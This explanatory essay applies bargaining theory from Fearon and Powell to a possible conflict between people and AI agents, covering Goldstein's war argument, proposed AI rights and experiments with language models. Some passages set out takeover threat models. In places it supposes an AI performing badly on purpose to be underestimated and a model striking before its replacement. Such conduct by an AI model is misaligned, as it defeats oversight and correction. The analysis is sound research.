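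The model is too optimistic about people who stop trading with the AI agents. They can carry on as before because the model contains no land or energy for the two groups to compete over. In reality, a separate human economy would need both, and people would have to defend them against much stronger agents that could use them.

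## Whether bargaining between AI agents and people would fail

People and AI agents that want the same land could divide it instead of fighting over it. Fighting would destroy part of what both want, so some division should leave each side better off than a war. Scarcity gives them something to bargain over, but it does not explain why they would fail to agree. Political scientists have studied why states fail to agree and go to war, and some researchers now apply their answers to AI.

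### Fearon's model

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) describes two sides, A and B, that must divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, the war leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b. On average, A therefore gets p − a from fighting, and B gets 1 − p − b.

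Let x be A's share in a peaceful division. A prefers the division to war if x is more than p − a. B prefers the division if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. The bargaining range therefore runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the war.

Suppose A would win a war 60 percent of the time, and losses from fighting would equal 10 percent of the disputed resource's value for A and 15 percent for B. Both sides then prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 75 percent of the resource to war. If A grows strong enough to win 80 percent of the time, the range moves to between 70 and 95 percent but stays as wide as before, so in this model strength affects how much each side gets but not whether they fight.

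The model assumes that both sides agree on the odds, can divide the prize, and will keep the deal, but each assumption can fail.

### When strength is secret

Suppose A does not know how strong B is. B is equally likely to be strong, with a 60 percent chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 20 percent chance, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A strong B accepts no less than 0.5, while a weak B accepts 0.1. If A offers 0.5, B always accepts and A keeps 0.5. If A offers 0.1, a weak B accepts and A keeps 0.9, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.3 on average. The low offer gives A an average of 0.6, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

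B could say that it is strong, but it would say the same if it were weak. Fearon concludes that ignorance alone does not explain a war, because it leaves open why the sides did not share what they knew. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could hardly correct the Russians by explaining its plans, since that would have made the plans less likely to work.

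Whether bargaining fails depends partly on what the sides are hiding. In *Causes of War*, a survey of this research, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that if the sides hide only how much a war would hurt them, a mediator can keep the peace by dividing the prize in proportion to strength. If strength itself is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even when courts could enforce the result, because strong sides must receive more and only the risk of war keeps weak sides from pretending to be strong.

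### When a deal would not hold

A commitment problem arises when both sides want a deal but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each could safely shoot the other in the back. Suppose two sides are contesting a prize worth 1, whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, and each side loses 0.15 by fighting. Either side can then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no split of the prize gives both that much. Both would still prefer half the prize to a war in which neither had the advantage of surprise, but they would need a third party, such as a sheriff, to enforce the split.

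A similar problem arises when one side is becoming stronger. The declining side may attack early because it expects a worse deal later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack. Concessions can make this worse when what is conceded is a source of strength, such as high ground overlooking a border. Compensating an AI agent with compute could have the same drawback. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power cause the problem in all these cases, including the surprise attack.

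Powell also points out that peace can use up a lot of resources if both sides must stay armed. Suppose two equal sides each receive 50 units a year and spend 10 of them on weapons. Each side would lose 150 units in a war, and the winner would then receive all 100 units a year and need no weapons. Each side can expect 40 units a year from peace, or 50 a year minus a one-time loss of 150 from war. If they look more than 15 years ahead, both expect more from fighting. Having to guard against AI agents permanently could likewise give people a reason to try to get rid of them.

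Fearon doubts that wars often start because a prize, such as a throne, seems impossible to divide. Rivals can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose two equally strong rivals would each lose 0.2 in a war over a throne worth 1. Each can expect 0.5 from a coin toss and 0.3 from war. After the toss, though, the loser has nothing and could still expect 0.3 by fighting. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another commitment problem.

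### Goldstein's argument about AI

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) argues that bargaining is especially likely to fail between people and AI agents. It considers agents whose goals conflict with people's, who can reason strategically and who are about as powerful as humanity. They would not need a government of their own to fight a war, since a civil war or guerrilla campaign takes less organisation.

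Goldstein's first premise is that both sides would find it hard to judge who would win a war between people and AI agents. No such war has ever happened, and scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to how an AI system would perform in one. Biological weapons might not affect an AI system, and it might fight mainly through computer networks. Researchers also understand little about how AI systems reach their decisions.

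However, two sides can be very uncertain about who would win and still agree on a division, for example if both think the odds are even. Goldstein accepts this but argues that people and AI agents may interpret the same evidence differently, that either side might bluff, and that some people will assume a machine could never beat them. In the first example, with war costs of 0.10 and 0.15, no division is acceptable to both sides if A rates its own chance of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than B does.

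People can also study an AI system in ways no general can study an enemy, by copying it and testing it in thousands of simulated situations. This should reduce disagreement as long as the system does not perform badly on purpose. A system that wanted people to underestimate it would have a reason to perform badly, just as Japan had a reason to hide its plans.

The second premise is that AI capabilities would grow fast and sometimes suddenly. Goldstein cites research in which language models seemed to gain new abilities suddenly as they grew larger, and adds that AI systems could speed up their own improvement. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, if a ten-digit answer counts as right only when every digit is right, raising a model's accuracy per digit from 90 to 99 percent raises its score from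 35 to 90 percent. But an attack might also require every step to go right, in which case steady progress could still cause a sudden shift in power.

Gradual shifts in power are easier to handle. According to Baliga and Sjöström, two sides may be able to avoid war through a series of short-term deals if strength changes smoothly as one gets richer. People can also decide whether to build stronger AI systems, whereas an ordinary declining power cannot decide whether its rival grows. But holding back requires companies and countries to restrain one another, which they have found hard to do.

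The declining side could also be an AI agent. If a company plans to replace its current model with one that has different goals, that model's best chance of getting what it wants may be now. Slower progress would give it more time but would not remove its reason to act before the replacement.

Goldstein's third premise concerns what happens once fighting starts. Enemies sometimes limit a war without a formal agreement, for instance by stopping at a river or not using nuclear weapons. Each side expects the other to notice the limit and has something similar to protect. AI agents might have no civilians, cities or territory, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein illustrates the problem with these payoffs:

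| | B fights a limited war | B fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| A fights a limited war | 0.4 each | A 0, B 0.3 |
| A fights a total war | A 0.3, B 0 | 0.1 each |

Both sides do best if both limit the war. But each should limit it only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

This premise better explains why a war might become total than why one would start. If both sides know in advance that they could not limit a war, they have more reason to avoid it. AI agents trained on human writing would also know which limits people consider important, and people could propose new ones. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing "price lists", which could match each human city with a computing centre that people would destroy in retaliation.

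Goldstein's other remedies include better tests of AI capabilities, war games, a cap on how fast AI improves, and more trade. AI agents could also vote in existing democracies or receive a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. A territory would give both sides a clear border to respect, but it would give AI agents a safe place to build up strength. Voting would be hard to arrange for agents that can copy themselves, since whoever made the most copies could win.

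The limit to roughly equal powers also matters. Goldstein compares AI agents far stronger than humans to people stepping on an anthill, who lose too little by it to need a bargain. Fearon's formula still gives a bargaining range in such a case, but the range offers people little, as in the earlier example of an agent that would win 99 times out of 100.

### When growth is a reason to attack early

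Growth increases what both sides would lose in a war, but it can also make an early victory more valuable. This example combines Fearon's argument about rising powers with Powell's assumption that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. The prize is worth 1 today and g tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today gets what remains of both today's and tomorrow's prizes. The declining side would win with probability p₁ today and p₂ tomorrow. The rising side makes the offers and cannot commit to generous ones later.

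Tomorrow, the rising side will offer only what the declining side could get by fighting then, which is (1 − d)p₂g. Today, it can offer at most the whole prize, 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + (1 − d)p₂g to the declining side, while attacking today is worth (1 − d)p₁(1 + g). Attacking is worth more if

(1 − d)(p₁ + g(p₁ − p₂)) > 1

If the declining side's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 percent and war destroys nothing, it attacks when g is above 5. If war destroys 30 percent of the prize, it attacks when g is above about 9.3:

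| Tomorrow's prize (g) | Attack today | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.10 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| 20 | 7.35 | 6.60 |

In the row where g is 10, the two sides together expect 7.7 units from war but would have 11 in peace. The declining side attacks anyway, because getting all of today's prize would not make up for its weaker position tomorrow. At 20 percent annual growth, an economy grows 9.3-fold in about 12 years. At 2 percent, that would take about 113 years, leaving much more time to find a solution.

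Growth alone does not cause the attack. If the declining side's chances stayed at 50 percent, it would never attack, however large g became, but if they fell to 10 percent, it would attack when g was above about 2.3.

Several changes to this illustrative example would reverse the result. The simplest is a promise that the rising side cannot break. When g is 10, guaranteeing the declining side a little more than 35 percent of the prize on both days would prevent the war and leave the rising side almost 65 percent. Without such a promise, the two sides could still avoid war by evenly splitting what peace saves tomorrow. The declining side would then get 4.3 units tomorrow instead of 2.8, in addition to anything it receives today.

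Fearon suggests another solution: the rising side gives up some of the sources of its new strength. For instance, an AI agent might let people keep control of the power supply to its chips, but it would have to trust them not to take advantage of that control.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption may be that the prize grows as much after a war as in peace. People who destroyed the AI agents would lose the growth those agents would have produced. If the economy stopped growing after a war, attacking today would be worth only 0.7 units to the declining side in the example, less than it could get from peace at any g. People might still attack if they expected to build safer AI systems afterwards. An attack would also be less attractive if people valued additional wealth less as they got richer.

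### Contracts and property for AI agents

The example assumes that growth happens whether or not the two sides cooperate. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade can instead make each side more valuable to the other. They start from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company can switch off a system whose goals it dislikes, and the police would help if the system resisted. Each side can attack the other or ignore it:

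| | AI agents ignore people | AI agents attack |
|---|---|---|
| People ignore AI agents | 3,000 each | People 0, AI agents 5,000 |
| People attack | People 5,000, AI agents 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. The numbers are invented, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions could produce a different game.

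A right not to be switched off might not help. Suppose people don't destroy AI agents but make them work for human goals, so that the agents get 1,500 of the 5,000 units. The agents then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000 to them, and people keep 3,500, more than they would get by leaving the agents alone. But if there are only 3,999 units to divide, no transfer works, because the agents need more than 1,000 and people must keep more than 3,000. AI agents would also doubt that people would respect a right that costs them money.

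Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI agents be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies can. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because there might be nobody left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a new drug. Both sides benefit from each contract, and they would lose those benefits if a war ended the trade.

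If this trade adds 10,000 units to what each side gets from peace, each gets 13,000 in total. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5,000, so neither side wants to attack unless it expects an attack. Peace is the better choice for each side if it thinks the chance that the other will be peaceful is greater than one in nine. If trade adds only 2,500, that chance must be greater than two in three. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting AI agents legal rights would also help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

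This calculation keeps the winner's gain at 5,000 however much trade brings. But an AI side that could make everything it buys from people would not lose the benefits of that trade by winning a war. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal does little good once people have nothing useful left to sell or AI agents could win with almost no losses. They expect both conditions to be a long way off, because the agents would have to win before people could do much damage, even to people's own factories and power plants.

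Trade can also leave people without enough to live on, as with the worker whose wage bought only half a day's food. If AI agents could own property, any taxes to support such people would have to be low enough that the agents still gained from trade.

Another objection is that property would help AI agents gain power, because they could buy chips, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, and would let courts stop recognising an agent's contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. These rules would be hard to enforce if a wealthy agent could pay people to break them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in December 2025 against giving legal rights to AI, because people might no longer be allowed to switch it off. Salib and Goldstein would answer that the threat of shutdown itself gives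 an agent a reason to attack. Their argument is strongest if AI agents with unwanted goals already exist and people cannot easily control them. If people can still control AI systems, giving up some of that control is a greater risk.

### When very capable agents would still fight

AI agents might be better than people at making deals. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, Clifton suggests that agents could give others copies of themselves to inspect, or build a successor designed to obey a treaty. These measures would help with both secret information and broken promises.

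But the ability to start a war might come before the ability to build such a successor, and an agent that stops to make itself easier to inspect could fall behind its rivals. Highly complex agents may also be impossible to check fully. Clifton adds that a slightly better ability to make commitments could make matters worse, because agents can use it to commit to threats as well as promises.

Two agents can fail to agree even when they know each other's strength and can keep any promise. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and each can either commit to demanding 70 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents get 50 each. If only one commits, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both commit, they fight and get 10 each. Committing is the better choice if the other agent is less than 50 percent likely to commit. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits half the time, they fight a quarter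 of the time, and each gets 40 on average.

An agreed fallback for incompatible demands can reduce the losses from such clashes, but it must not reward stubbornness. If each agent in this example got 40 from a clash instead of 10, committing would always be the better choice, so both would commit every time and get only 40 each.

DiGiovanni's 2026 essay from the same group, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, gives agents more flexible choices. Before bargaining, each agent chooses a procedure that can respond to the other's procedure. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. Agents can also delay committing until they know more, or stop receiving information so that a rival gains nothing by committing first. This last tactic is dangerous if both agents use it. DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment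 is fully credible and that neither side has secret information, so bargaining can fail in this way without either of Fearon's main causes.

Some agents might also want conflict. Clifton worries that training can produce spite if developers select the agents that score highest relative to others, since an agent can then improve its ranking by harming a rival. Developers could avoid such training, and they could also give an agent a "surrogate goal", such as treating a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat to its owner. A rival could then threaten to simulate clouds instead, and carrying out that threat would do little harm.

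### Experiments with language models

Language models can already negotiate with one another. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for AI negotiators and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm negotiators did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. The negotiators could not attack each other, so the study shows how they bargain when the worst outcome is no deal.

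Sharing a resource over time is harder. Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this in 2024 with groups of five AI agents that fished in a simulated lake. The lake started with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents left each month doubled, up to 100 tonnes. The fish would always recover if each agent took 10 tonnes a month, but they would be gone in the first month if each took 20. Even the best of the 15 models tested kept the resource going for a full year in fewer than 54 percent of runs. Talking to one another helped the agents cooperate.

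AI models that reason more may cooperate less. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points to keep or put into a common pool, then doubled the pool and split it equally among the players. In a group of four, a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, but everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while its o1 model, which reasons step by step before answering, contributed 20 percent of the time. In game theory, keeping the points is the best choice for a selfish player who cannot make a binding agreement.

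The most worrying results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne had three leading models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or fully give in to its opponent. The sample is small, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win because nobody could die. Their behaviour is still a reason not to let such models make military decisions.

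GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and newer ones may behave differently. None of these experiments gave AI agents resources they could keep or a real chance to overpower people. Still, the experiments provide some evidence against the hope that more intelligent agents will find a peaceful bargain simply because one exists.
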